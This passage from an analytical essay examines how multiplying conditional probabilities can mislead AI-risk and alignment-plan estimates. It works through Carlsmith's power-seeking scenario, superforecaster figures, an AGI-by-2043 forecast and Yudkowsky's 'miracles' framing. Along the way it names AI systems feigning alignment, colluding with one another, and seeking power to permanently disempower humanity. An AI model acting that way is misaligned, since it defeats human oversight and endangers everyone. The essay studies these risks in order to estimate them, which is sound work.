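Most cases fall somewhere between. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a plan has three backups that each work 90% of the time if alignment is easy and 10% if it is hard. Each backup alone has a 50% chance of working. But if the first fails, alignment is probably hard, so the second has only an 18% chance. If that fails too, the third has an 11% chance. The chance that at least one works is about 64%. A common cause therefore makes a plan less likely to succeed when it needs only one thing to go right, although it helps a plan that needs everything to go right.

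Safety engineers know that one cause can defeat two barriers. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, splits the risk for two barriers into the probability c that one cause defeats both and the probabilities q₁ and q₂ that each fails by itself. Both barriers then fail with probability c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂. If each fails by itself once in 100 times, both fail once in 10,000 times without a shared cause. A shared cause with a probability of one in 1,000 makes the joint failure about eleven times as likely. The paper's suggested remedy is to build the barriers on different technologies, signals and power sources.

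People have tried the same approach with software, by having separate teams write a program from one specification and letting the versions vote on each answer. In 1986, Knight and Leveson found that such versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Programmers with similar training tend to misread the same passages and make mistakes on the same hard cases.

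AI systems have the same problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 48 programs written by AI agents, and again found many shared failures. Nogueira and colleagues (2026) compared twelve language models on 224 problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a majority vote among five programs gave less than half the reliability gain expected if their failures were independent. The same paper cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models improve, and that a model acting as judge favors models that resemble it. These findings count against plans in which AI systems check each other.

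Backups can still be worth having when their failures are correlated, as Hatton found for multiple versions in later work that Ron and colleagues cite. An estimator who lacks measurements can at least judge each backup's chance of success assuming that all the earlier ones have failed.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) ask how much alignment techniques share their weaknesses. They compare a single technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail in only one of every ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if they always failed together. The single technique would then be ten times safer than the ten combined.

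They compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. In plain terms, the conditions are:

- developers won't or can't pay the extra cost of safety
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- models learn early on to pretend to be aligned
- AI systems collude with each other
- a narrow piece of training makes a model behave badly in general
- checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it
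- lessons from alignment training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways

Based on the literature, Dung and Mai judged the condition in each pair to be a weakness of the technique, not a weakness, or unclear. The totals below count the marks in their table.

| Technique | How it works | Weaknesses | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate outputs, and training favors the ones they like | 5 | 0 |
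| AI feedback | An AI does the rating, using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and adjust the internal patterns behind a behavior | 2 | 0 |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs, which then learn from the combined result | 2 | 0 |
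| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1 | 2 |

The three techniques that need few extra resources and fit current training methods (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization) share five weaknesses, and Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone carries high risk. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, dangerous generalization, so the pair looks promising if researchers can make them work together. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general system. Dangerous generalization is a weakness of every technique except Scientist AI, and Dung and Mai rank it among the most pressing research problems.

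They also favor Scientist AI and iterated amplification for having the fewest weaknesses, although both are expensive enough that they doubt private companies would choose them. The case for iterated amplification is weak because their table rates it as not prone to deception or collusion, while their text says it may be prone to both. Counting those two would give it four weaknesses, twice as many as representation engineering. They also describe extreme capabilities as a weakness of Scientist AI in the text but mark this as unclear in the table.

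A larger limitation is that the table contains no probabilities. Dung and Mai count something as a weakness if it creates a "non-negligible" chance of failure, which could mean 2% or 90%, so two techniques with the same marks could fail at very different rates. They also leave out monitoring, testing and governance, which make up much of Google's second line of defense and most of Anthropic's bumpers. They call their analysis exploratory.

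Their general advice, which doesn't depend on the individual marks, is that a technique with unusual weaknesses can be worth more than a more reliable one with common weaknesses. Suppose the existing technique fails 20% of the time. Adding a new one that fails 10% of the time, but only when the existing one also fails, lowers the joint failure rate to 10%. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, independently of the existing one, lowers it to 6%.

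### Long lists of alternatives

Someone who looks for alternative routes can overdo it and commit the reverse multiple-stage fallacy, in which slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes makes success seem nearly certain.

A reader of the LessWrong copy of *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* suggested combining measures that take few resources and don't interfere with anything else, such as publishing stories in which AI systems behave well, in the hope that models will learn from them. Each measure is unlikely to work, but together they might be likely to succeed. If twenty such measures each have an independent 5% chance of working, there is a 64% chance that at least one works. If one obstacle would defeat them all, that chance could be as low as 5%. The measures may still be worth trying because they take so few resources, but the 64% figure depends on the assumption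 of independence.

However the routes depend on one another, the chance that at least one works is no lower than the chance of the most likely route and no higher than the sum of all their chances. For a long list, these limits are far apart. With ten routes at 20% each, the chance that at least one works can be anywhere from 20% to 100%, and is 89% if they are independent. In the example where alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, ten backups succeed 83% of the time, compared with 99.9% if they were independent, because each of the seven extra backups is unlikely to work if alignment is hard.

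Soares's list of what survival requires is open to the same error, because each requirement is also a way to fail.

### How much the missing routes matter

Carlsmith's six conditions gave about a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070, which he agreed was a lower bound. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he adds "a percentage point or two" for catastrophes that don't fit all six conditions, and calls the adjustment unprincipled. For example, developers might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. At least one condition fails in 95% of his cases, so the adjustment implies only a 1 or 2% chance of catastrophe in those cases. He wrote that he would be much less worried if he learned that one of the conditions was false.

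Soares thought the answer was still much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he put some extra probability on catastrophes outside the list, mostly from accidental release and odd violations of one clause or another. Carlsmith replied that almost any story of catastrophe includes severe damage and the loss of human control, and that most also involve strong incentives and a hard alignment problem. He didn't think the missing routes came close to half of the total risk, and even if they were half, his 5% estimate would only double to 10%.

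Routes to catastrophe that Carlsmith's conditions leave out can't explain much of the gap between his 5% and Soares's 77%. To close it, Carlsmith would have to believe that catastrophe follows about 76% of the time when at least one of his conditions is false. Soares put the probability that powerful AI is feasible by 2070 at 85%, and such AI could hardly cause a catastrophe by then if nobody could build it. The missing routes could therefore raise his 77% to 85% at most.

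The LessWrong essay that blames most of the error on correlation agrees with Carlsmith here. Six conditions can hold or fail in 64 combinations, and at least one condition fails in 63 of them. The essay argues that most of those 63 add little to the probability of catastrophe, because a catastrophe would usually imply that the conditions had held. It makes an exception for the condition that alignment is hard, since people might lose control through large networks of AI systems that are each aligned.

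This reasoning is much weaker for an alignment plan. A catastrophe caused by AI nearly always requires powerful AI, but a good outcome doesn't require early AI systems to have done honest alignment research. People might do the research themselves, or governments might hold back the stronger systems until somebody finds a method. An estimator can put a number on this by turning the question around:

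P(success) = P(all hold) ÷ P(all hold given success)

The second probability is the share of successful futures in which every listed condition held. Carlsmith's adjustment implies a share of roughly 70 to 85% for his catastrophes. For the five-condition plan, the conditions multiply to 0.55 and the success rate is 0.64, which implies a share of about 85%. That seems high for a plan that is only one of several ways to reach a good outcome. If the estimator lowers the share to 50% but keeps the product at 0.55, the formula gives a 110% chance of success, which is impossible. Anyone who believes half of the good futures would come about some other way has to give the five conditions a joint probability below 0.5.

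## Published estimates that multiplied, and how they fared

Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI is the best-documented use of the method. He published a probability and a reason for each of his six conditions, and many other people have since given their own probabilities for the same conditions.

### Carlsmith's six conditions

The list concerns AI systems that Carlsmith calls APS, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These systems outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to work out what they would achieve by gaining power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the conditions above it hold.

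| Condition (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned ones seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
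| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 20% doubt about incentives comes mainly from the possibility that collections of specialized systems could do most of the work without any planning. On the third condition, he expected perfect alignment to be very difficult, but he thought that alignment good enough for the situations a system would really meet might be manageable, and that ordinary testing should expose many problems before release. He gave the fourth 65% because he expected some developers to be careless, although smaller failures would first have put people on guard. He gave the fifth only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, is far short of humanity losing control of its future.

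*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* lists three ways that multiplying probabilities can mislead, and they match the three faults Yudkowsky identified. But it warns that using very few conditions, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things the conclusion requires. A bias in one method also doesn't show that another method is better.

He also doubted the story as a whole. It felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought that visions of this type usually turn out wrong, often in ways nobody had discussed. He also thought that the people he talked to about the subject could have pushed his numbers up, because most of them were friends and colleagues who were already worried about it.

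He tested how much the result depended on his choices by using low and then high estimates for the conditions, which gave about 1% and about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations were fresh in his mind. If the six probabilities were equal, each would have to be about 46% to give a product of 1%, 61% to give 5%, and 86% to give 40%. Raising each probability from 61% to 86% therefore raises the product about eightfold.

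Carlsmith's three-condition version gives 65% to APS systems becoming feasible, 35% to the alignment problem being hard in the sense above, and 20% to misaligned systems then causing a catastrophe. The second number is lower than the 40% in the long list because it no longer assumes strong incentives. In the long list, strong incentives and hard alignment have a joint probability of 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%. The other 3 points must come from the 20% of cases with weak incentives, which puts hard alignment at 15% in those cases and allows for sizeable dependence between the two conditions.

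The short list's product is 4.6%, slightly below the long list's 5.1%. The two figures are strictly inconsistent, because every future that meets all six conditions also meets all three, so the short list can't be less probable. The difference is far smaller than the uncertainty Carlsmith described, but it runs counter to the usual complaint that a longer list gives a lower answer.

The positive versions that Soares criticized gave about a 95% chance of survival. Carlsmith didn't think the rewording did much to remove bias, though he found the cross-checking somewhat helpful.

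In May 2022, thirteen months after making the report public, he wrote that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, which could have come from raising both 40% figures to 57% or from many other changes.

### Other people's numbers for the same list

Soares gave 77% on the three-condition list and 69% on the six-condition one. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, to forecast the six conditions. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) summarizes the results. The forecasters worked alone at first, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and made their last updates in May 2023. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, paid for the project.

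| Condition | Superforecasters (median) | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 80% | 65% | 85% |
| Strong incentives | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| Alignment is much harder | 58% | 40% | 90% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 65% | 95% |
| Humanity loses power | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 40% | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 0.2% | 5% | 69% |
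| Stated overall estimate | 1% | 5%, later over 10% | 77% or more |

The superforecasters gave the first three conditions a joint probability of 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. But given those conditions, they put the joint probability of the last three at 0.5%, compared with 25% for Carlsmith and 90% for Soares. Nearly all of the disagreement is therefore about whether people would contain misaligned systems once such systems were in use.

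Soares and Carlsmith debated this in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Soares thinks that few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so he expects few warnings of that size. He also doubts that people would learn from one. He cited the coronavirus as a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicted that governments would not even ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

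Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly convincing but noted that people reacted strongly to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. If an AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he would expect research bans and intense international coordination. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but doubted that an AI would do that much harm and then stop.

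Carlsmith attributed the gap to giving more weight than Soares to optimistic possibilities on many questions, including how easy alignment is, when powerful AI will arrive and how competent governments are. He therefore sees a real chance of "no" on many conditions where Soares is above 90%, "and this adds up".

The superforecasters also disagreed with Carlsmith about the last condition, which they put at 40% and he put at 95%. Someone can believe that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity and still not count this as an existential catastrophe, if they think the future those systems build might be good. Carlsmith considers this partly a question of ethics, so he was less inclined to defer to forecasters about it. Replacing their 40% with his 95% raises their product to 0.5%.

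### Products and direct estimates

The superforecasters' survey included a question about the multiple-stage fallacy, which asked whether the probability they got by multiplying differed much from the one they would have given directly, and in which direction. Carlsmith's summary quotes the question but doesn't tally the answers. The medians suggest that the direct figure was higher, since the group's overall estimate was 1% and its six medians multiply to 0.2%.

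But that fivefold difference doesn't show that the forecasters distrusted their own products, because the product of medians can differ from the median of products. Suppose three forecasters judge two conditions. One gives 90% and 20%, another gives 20% and 90%, and the third gives 20% to both. Their products are 18%, 18% and 4%. If each forecaster's overall estimate equals their own product, the median overall estimate is 18%. But the median for each condition is 20%, and multiplying those two medians gives 4%.

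Other reviewers of the report had filled in a very similar survey, and nine of them estimated both the probability of every condition and the overall risk. For eight of the nine, the overall estimate is within a percentage point of the product of their probabilities for the conditions, which suggests that most of them simply multiplied. One of the eight was Lifland, who had warned that Carlsmith's way of splitting up the risk might bias reviewers toward low estimates. His probabilities multiply to 30%, the same as his overall estimate.

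The exception was Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who had raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a worry. His six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. This one clear departure from the product was upward, as critics of multiplying would expect. The other eight overall estimates are little evidence of whether the products were too low, because an estimate that someone gets by multiplying can't serve as a check on multiplying.

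### How much of the gap is method

The superforecasters' 1% and Soares's 77% are 76 percentage points apart. Soares's figure fell by eight points when he used six conditions instead of three, and the superforecasters' figure falls by less than one point if their product replaces their overall estimate. These changes total about nine points, or an eighth of the gap, but they partly cancel because the longer list of conditions lowers both figures. If both sides use that list, they are still 69 points apart.

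A critic could reply that the method had already distorted the individual probabilities before anyone multiplied them. But shading estimates toward 50% can't explain the superforecasters' most influential number, the 5% they gave to humanity losing power, which is much farther from 50% than Carlsmith's 40%. If Soares's numbers replaced all of theirs except that one, the product would still be only 3.6%.

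The superforecasters may have failed to imagine fully what a world with a trillion dollars of AI damage would look like, in which case the 5% is too low. But the survey also asked, without using the list, for the chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070, and they said only 6%. Soares's three numbers imply about a 90% chance by 2070, 130 years sooner, if APS systems are feasible by then. AGI and APS systems aren't defined identically, but that difference can't plausibly turn 6% into 90%, so most of the gap must come from beliefs about AI.

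Wording mattered on a smaller scale. The superforecasters gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070 and APS systems 80%. Carlsmith accepts that the definitions differ but isn't sure they differ enough to justify the gap. Replacing 80% with 40% would halve the product, a change by the same factor of two as his own revision from 5% to 10%.

Multiplying the 6% by the 40% gives a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and causes a catastrophe by 2200. This is consistent with the 1% estimate for catastrophe by 2070, since it allows another 130 years.

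Carlsmith lowered his estimate only slightly in response to the superforecasters. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he didn't know how far to trust their track record on questions about the distant future. He also pointed out that much depends on how people weigh considerations that everybody already knows about. Superforecasters may be better than others at this weighing, and it is hard to argue about.

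### Ten conditions for transformative AGI by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used a longer list for a question about timing. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took to mean $25 an hour or less, with robots for the physical work.

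| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Chip and power production grows enormously | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 90% |
| Caution prompted by AI doesn't delay it | 90% | 95% |
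| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 95% |
| Depressions don't derail it | 95% | 98% |
| Product | 0.4% | 41% |

The lowest number, 16%, rests on an estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders judged computer hardware to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and expected it to improve by no more than about a hundredfold within 15 years. They also estimated that AGI might need 10,000 times more or less computation than a brain, and sometimes allowed for an even wider range. They combined these two estimates to get 16%.

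They knew that multiplying ten factors almost always gives a small product, and in one section of the paper they ask, "Is our framework a trick?" There they discuss Silver's forecast and two ways to cheat: ignoring parallel paths to the outcome and multiplying unconditional probabilities. To avoid the first, they chose conditions general enough to cover many technical approaches. On the second, they said they had adjusted their numbers for the earlier conditions, both up and down. In a world close to AGI, they expected chip factories to be built much faster than today, but also a greater danger of war and strict regulation, because governments would feel threatened.

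As a further test, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders applied the list to 2100 and got 41%, which they took as evidence that the framework can produce a high number. Any list can do that if its entries are high enough. Silver's six stages at 95% each would have given Trump a 74% chance. The test shows that they didn't rig the list to give low answers whatever the date, but it can't show that their numbers for 2043 are right, or that AGI needs every condition on the list.

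An appendix to the paper describes 20 futures without transformative AGI by 2043 and 2 futures with it, and derives a neutral starting guess of 2/22, or 9%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that if they had listed 2 futures without it and 20 with it, the same reasoning would have given 91%. They wanted to show that 0.4% isn't necessarily more extreme than 20% or 50%. But counting scenarios can't justify any of these three estimates, because the result depends on which scenarios are listed.

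#### Requirements that can trade off

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected to the structure of the estimate in the comments on its forum version, also titled *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. He thought the list required far too much. He compared it to estimating the probability that the sum of five normally distributed quantities is above its mean as 1/2⁵, or about 3%, by requiring each quantity to be above its own mean. The correct answer is 50%, since a high value in one quantity can make up for a low value in another.

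Using conditional probabilities doesn't fix this, because the 3% is a correct estimate of the wrong quantity. Christiano says Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's conditions also trade off against one another. Better algorithms need fewer chips. A very capable AI could do physical work with existing robots, while a weaker one would need much better robots. A war might slow everything down without pushing AGI past 2043.

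Sanders replied that the 70% for war was the chance that no war would delay AGI beyond 2043, not the chance of peace. Christiano then questioned whether it was a separate condition, since it seemed to correct for leaving war out of the earlier numbers. If so, he wrote, the list should also include corrections for things that could make AGI arrive sooner.

The table's last five probabilities are open to a similar question. If the first five conditions hold by 2043, then the algorithms, cheap computation, robots and chips already exist, and little remains for a war or a depression to derail. The last five probabilities multiply to 38%. Leaving them out raises the overall product to 1.1%, which is nearly three times as high but still far below what the contest's judges expected.

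Christiano also withdrew his criticism that the paper left out the possibility of algorithms much more efficient than the brain, after a closer reading showed him that its cost estimate allowed for them. That left him unsure what the 60% and the 40% measured. He and Sanders agreed that they mainly disagreed about how much AI would speed up its own development, and Christiano expected this effect to shorten the timeline radically.

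#### The list in late 2026

Nobody can score the forecast yet because its deadline is sixteen years away, but some of its reasoning is already out of date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders described GPT-4, the strongest public model when they wrote, as having little ability to plan, reflect or search. Models in late 2026 work as agents that plan and finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. The first two conditions should now get higher probabilities, at least for work done on a computer.

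Raising them changes the product surprisingly little. It would be 1.7% if both were certain, and 8% if the chance of running costs falling far enough also rose from 16% to 80%. The rest of the reduction comes from robots, chip production and avoiding the five derailments, whose probabilities multiply to about 10%. Progress in software is only indirect evidence about those. Someone who thinks the forecast is badly wrong therefore has to argue either that these conditions are much more likely than the paper estimates or, like Christiano, that AGI doesn't need all of them.

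Other forecasters expect AGI much sooner. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* gives a median estimate of January 2035, made in January 2026 by a member of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. That implies a chance above 50% by 2043, although this forecaster's definition of AGI may not require cheap robots. The forecaster's median was 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 that November, so forecasts made without a long list of conditions aren't very stable either.

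AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group's forecasts have since moved earlier, with Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding going from late 2029 to mid 2028. He counts coding as fully automated when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The list can be tested before 2043. Once some conditions have clearly held, the remaining ones imply a new probability, which can be compared with other forecasters' estimates at the time. Prediction markets exposed the error in Silver's estimate this way after four of his six stages. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's numbers imply only a 10% chance of AGI by 2043 once the first three conditions hold, and 38% once all five technical ones do. If well-informed forecasters were near 90% after those five, the probabilities of avoiding derailment would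 look too low.

### Scoring multiplied forecasts

Kaufman had asked for more cases before anyone called multiplying probabilities a fallacy. He defended the approach as a way to think through the steps of something uncertain and to avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long projects take and what can go wrong.

He admitted that his first cryonics estimate had one of the flaws Yudkowsky described. Its many categories for "other" problems together gave a 75% chance of failure for unlisted reasons. He fixed this in a later version. He had also decided in advance how likely success would have to be for him to sign up, which made it harder to skew the result afterward.

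Kaufman's example of success was the conversion funnel, which companies use to estimate what share of a website's visitors will buy something. If 20% of visitors look at a product, 30% of those put it in their basket, and 50% of those pay, then 3% of visitors buy. Kaufman says such estimates do pretty well, and much better than guessing the final rate directly, though he gives no figures.

Multiplying the rates in a sales funnel avoids most of the problems that arise with an alignment plan. The company can measure each rate on people who have already completed the previous step, so the rates are conditional probabilities. They already reflect any differences between buyers and other visitors. There is also usually only one way to reach the final step. Nobody has observed thousands of alignment plans that met a condition such as "the early systems work honestly" and counted how many went on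 to meet the next one. Such data do exist for the agent benchmarks, but multiplying can still fail there if the rates come from separate runs.

Christiano also doubted that the method behind the 0.4% would have done well on historical cases. He said that success in practice would matter more than his theoretical objections, and asked about Sanders's forecasting record. Sanders had placed well in several tournaments, on questions such as how efficient solar cells would become and whether Amazon would deliver by drone. But Sanders advised against giving this much weight, and credited common sense, the time he had spent and luck. His results show that he can forecast, but not that multiplying ten probabilities helped him.

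Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey of direct predictions for 2025 with what happened. Researchers could test multiplying in a similar way by asking people for both a direct estimate and a product of probabilities on the same questions, all due to resolve within a year or so, and then scoring both.

The test would need many questions, because multiplied forecasts tend to be low and low forecasts take a long time to check. Suppose the products are all 5% but the events happen 15% of the time. In twenty forecasts, we would expect three events instead of the one implied by the products, but three or more would occur by chance about 8% of the time even if the products were right. In a hundred forecasts, we would expect fifteen events instead of five, and ten or more would occur by chance only about 3% of the time if the products were right. Far fewer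 than a hundred scored products have been published, and the best known is still Silver's 2%.

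## The claim that a plan needs several miracles

Pessimists about AI often dismiss an alignment plan by saying that it needs several miracles. They seldom give numbers, but they are in effect assigning the plan a low product score, because they mean that it will fail unless several very unlikely conditions all hold.

Yudkowsky gave the word "miracle" its meaning in this debate. In September 2021 he took questions from anonymous guests, and MIRI published the transcript as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. When one guest asked what researchers should work on, he said he didn't know. He saw no way out through hard work alone, but he thought people could hope for a miracle that violated some part of his background model, and prepare for it without knowing what it would be. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, later explained that "miracle" here means a surprising and favorable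 violation of the speaker's model, not an event with a negligible chance of happening.

What counts as a miracle therefore depends on whose model is used, so two people can count different numbers of miracles in the same plan. One example is the five-condition plan, in which early AI systems do alignment research. In late 2021 Yudkowsky debated a similar idea with the AI researcher Richard Ngo and called it "among the more plausible advance-specified miracles we could get". He thought that any research strong enough to matter would be dangerous because of its strength, and he compared asking for a safely weak system that could do it to asking for water that isn't wet. An earlier example imagined systems that are useful above a strength of 4 and that people can supervise below 6. Yudkowsky in effect denies that these ranges overlap.

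Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google's plan, summarized that debate and disagreed. He thought a plan would need some luck but no miracle. He considered it fairly likely that partial safeguards would hold until systems were strong enough to do the necessary work, and he saw a fair chance that the systems would end up with good enough goals without much effort. He also expected some cooperation to avoid the riskiest projects. Each of these would help even if the others failed.

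Critics of the pessimists also use the word "miracle". In another of MIRI's conversations, Carl Shulman, who studies the economics of AI, accepted that AI could dramatically speed up its own development. He objected to the further assumption that one secret algorithm with no weaker predecessors would produce a huge, sudden jump in performance. He told Bensinger that this would be a "separate, additional miracle" and would have to arrive just as the acceleration was starting.

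### Assuming a particular miracle

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted an essay that put humanity's chance of survival near zero and proposed that people aim to "die with dignity". He measured dignity by the log odds of survival, so he was advising people to keep improving the odds however bad they were. Part of the essay describes a person with a clever scheme who reasons that if it can't work, everyone is dead anyway, so they may as well assume it will.

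Yudkowsky's main objection was that the worlds that survive probably don't look like this. In those worlds people keep an accurate picture of their situation until the model breaks in their favor somewhere, and they are in a position to use the opening. Some miracle is much more likely than any particular one. If there were twenty possible favorable surprises, each with an independent 1% chance, at least one would occur 18% of the time. Someone who had staked everything on one of the twenty would be ready for it only 1% of the time. (Yudkowsky would surely consider 18% far too high.)

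He also thought that people make convenient assumptions repeatedly. Each time they meet an unpleasant fact, they tell themselves that they are doomed if it's true, so they may as well suppose it's false. Someone who makes five such assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being right, is planning for a world that has a 0.03% chance of being the real one. He wrote that if expected value could ever justify betting everything on an improbable assumption, a person could do it only once.

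His third reason was a discount for untested fields. If a scheme looked certain to work even to him, it might have a 50% chance in practice, and a scheme that looked 40% likely would have no chance at all. This discount is much steeper than halving, which would turn 40% into 20%. The steepness makes sense if visible flaws are evidence of hidden ones. In a product score, the hidden flaws are conditions missing from the list. An estimator who has already lowered every number to allow for surprises should not apply the discount again.

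In Bensinger's condensed version of the advice, researchers should favor ideas that already seem likely to work, or that would work in many different scenarios. Failing that, an idea should need at most one miracle, and that miracle should be unusually likely. He also suggested listing the more plausible miracles, deciding what evidence would show that one was happening, and planning how to respond.

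As an example of such preparation, Yudkowsky said in the 2021 discussion that he wanted somebody to build the capacity to run sizable, unpublished machine-learning projects staffed by trustworthy people. He thought any world that got a miracle would plausibly need it, because turning a technical breakthrough into a working system would take time, and meanwhile rivals could steal the code or copy published results. He opposed stirring up public fear of AI research partly because it might prevent the project that could use a miracle. One guest replied that this might happen, but that the chance was not near 100%.

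Others accepted the strategy but disliked the attitude. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the April essay, borrows a term from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an "out" is a card that could still win a losing game. Good players who are far behind identify their outs and play as though they will draw one. The reply presents this as the same strategy as Yudkowsky's, in a form its author found more motivating, and reports that a leading alignment researcher's motivation had suffered from hearing that every plan would fail.

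The reply also defends working on plans that need a lot to go right. It argues that any viable plan will probably need several things to succeed, and that it is legitimate to work on one of them even when the others look unlikely. That seems correct, because raising one condition's probability from 5% to 10% doubles the product whatever the other factors are, and the person doing the work doesn't have to believe that the other conditions will hold. Yudkowsky's warning applies to someone who plans as if those conditions already held.

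Readers noted that the comparison is weak because Magic players know what is in their deck, while in real life a person can mistake a hopeless scheme for an out or ruin outs that nobody has noticed. One reader pointed out that if the best remaining hope is that things are less bad than they look, ordinary careful play is better than gambling on a specific card. Another thought that a hundred people each playing to their own outs would often work against one another.

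### When miracles multiply

Suppose a pessimist thinks that a plan needs three miracles, and gives each a 5% chance if the pessimist's model of AI is right. The pessimist also admits a 10% chance that the model is so wrong that each miracle is 80% likely. Before any miracle happens, each has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 12.5%. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 0.2%. But the chance that all three happen is 0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9 × 0.05³, or about 5%.

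| Miracle | Chance that the model is wrong, given the earlier miracles | Conditional probability | Running product | Running product if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Second | 64% | 53% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| Third | 97% | 77% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

This is the common-cause calculation from the easy-or-hard example, with a possible mistake in the estimator's own model as the cause. The first miracle is the unlikely one. Once it happens, the model is probably wrong, and the next two are no longer very surprising. Nearly all of the 5% comes from the 10% chance of error, so the pessimist should spend more effort on estimating that chance than on the 5% for each miracle.

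The calculation holds only if a single mistake would produce all three miracles. Suppose the three are that training gives AI systems good goals, that those goals survive as the systems get stronger, and that rival governments agree to slow down. A pessimist who is wrong about how AI systems learn might be wrong about the first two together, but that mistake would have little bearing on what governments do. If the first two have a joint chance of 6.6% and the third is independent with a chance of 12.5%, the chance of all three is 6.6% × 12.5%, or 0.8%. That is four times the plain product and a sixth of the fully linked figure. Counting the separate mistakes the model would have to contain is more useful than counting the surprising events the plan needs.

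The mistake must also favor the plan. Yudkowsky noted that a mistake about rocketry usually makes the rocket explode sooner, and in a way its builders hadn't foreseen, rather than reach its target on half the expected fuel. If a pessimist's model has a 40% chance of being badly wrong, and three quarters of that probability is on errors that make things worse, the chance of a favorable error is only 10%.

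### Soares's reply to his own objection

Soares asked whether his own list of about fifteen requirements for survival committed the fallacy in reverse. He answered that the entries are correlated, mainly because the world is "derpy". He cited the American response to Covid, in which the federal government banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and warned citizens not to use such equipment. If humanity solved one problem on the list, that would be evidence that it could solve the others. So no matter how many problems he listed, his estimate of survival could not fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's future competence.

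Suppose there is a 5% chance that humanity is competent and would handle each of fifteen problems with probability 0.99. Otherwise, it handles each with probability 0.5. Multiplying the unconditional probabilities gives about 0.006%, but the true chance of handling all fifteen is 4.3%. With thirty problems it is still 3.7%. The lower bound on the overall chance is a little less firm than Soares suggests, because it holds only if a competent humanity would almost certainly solve every problem. If a competent humanity would solve each with probability 0.97 instead, the overall chance is 3.2% for fifteen problems and 2.0% for thirty.

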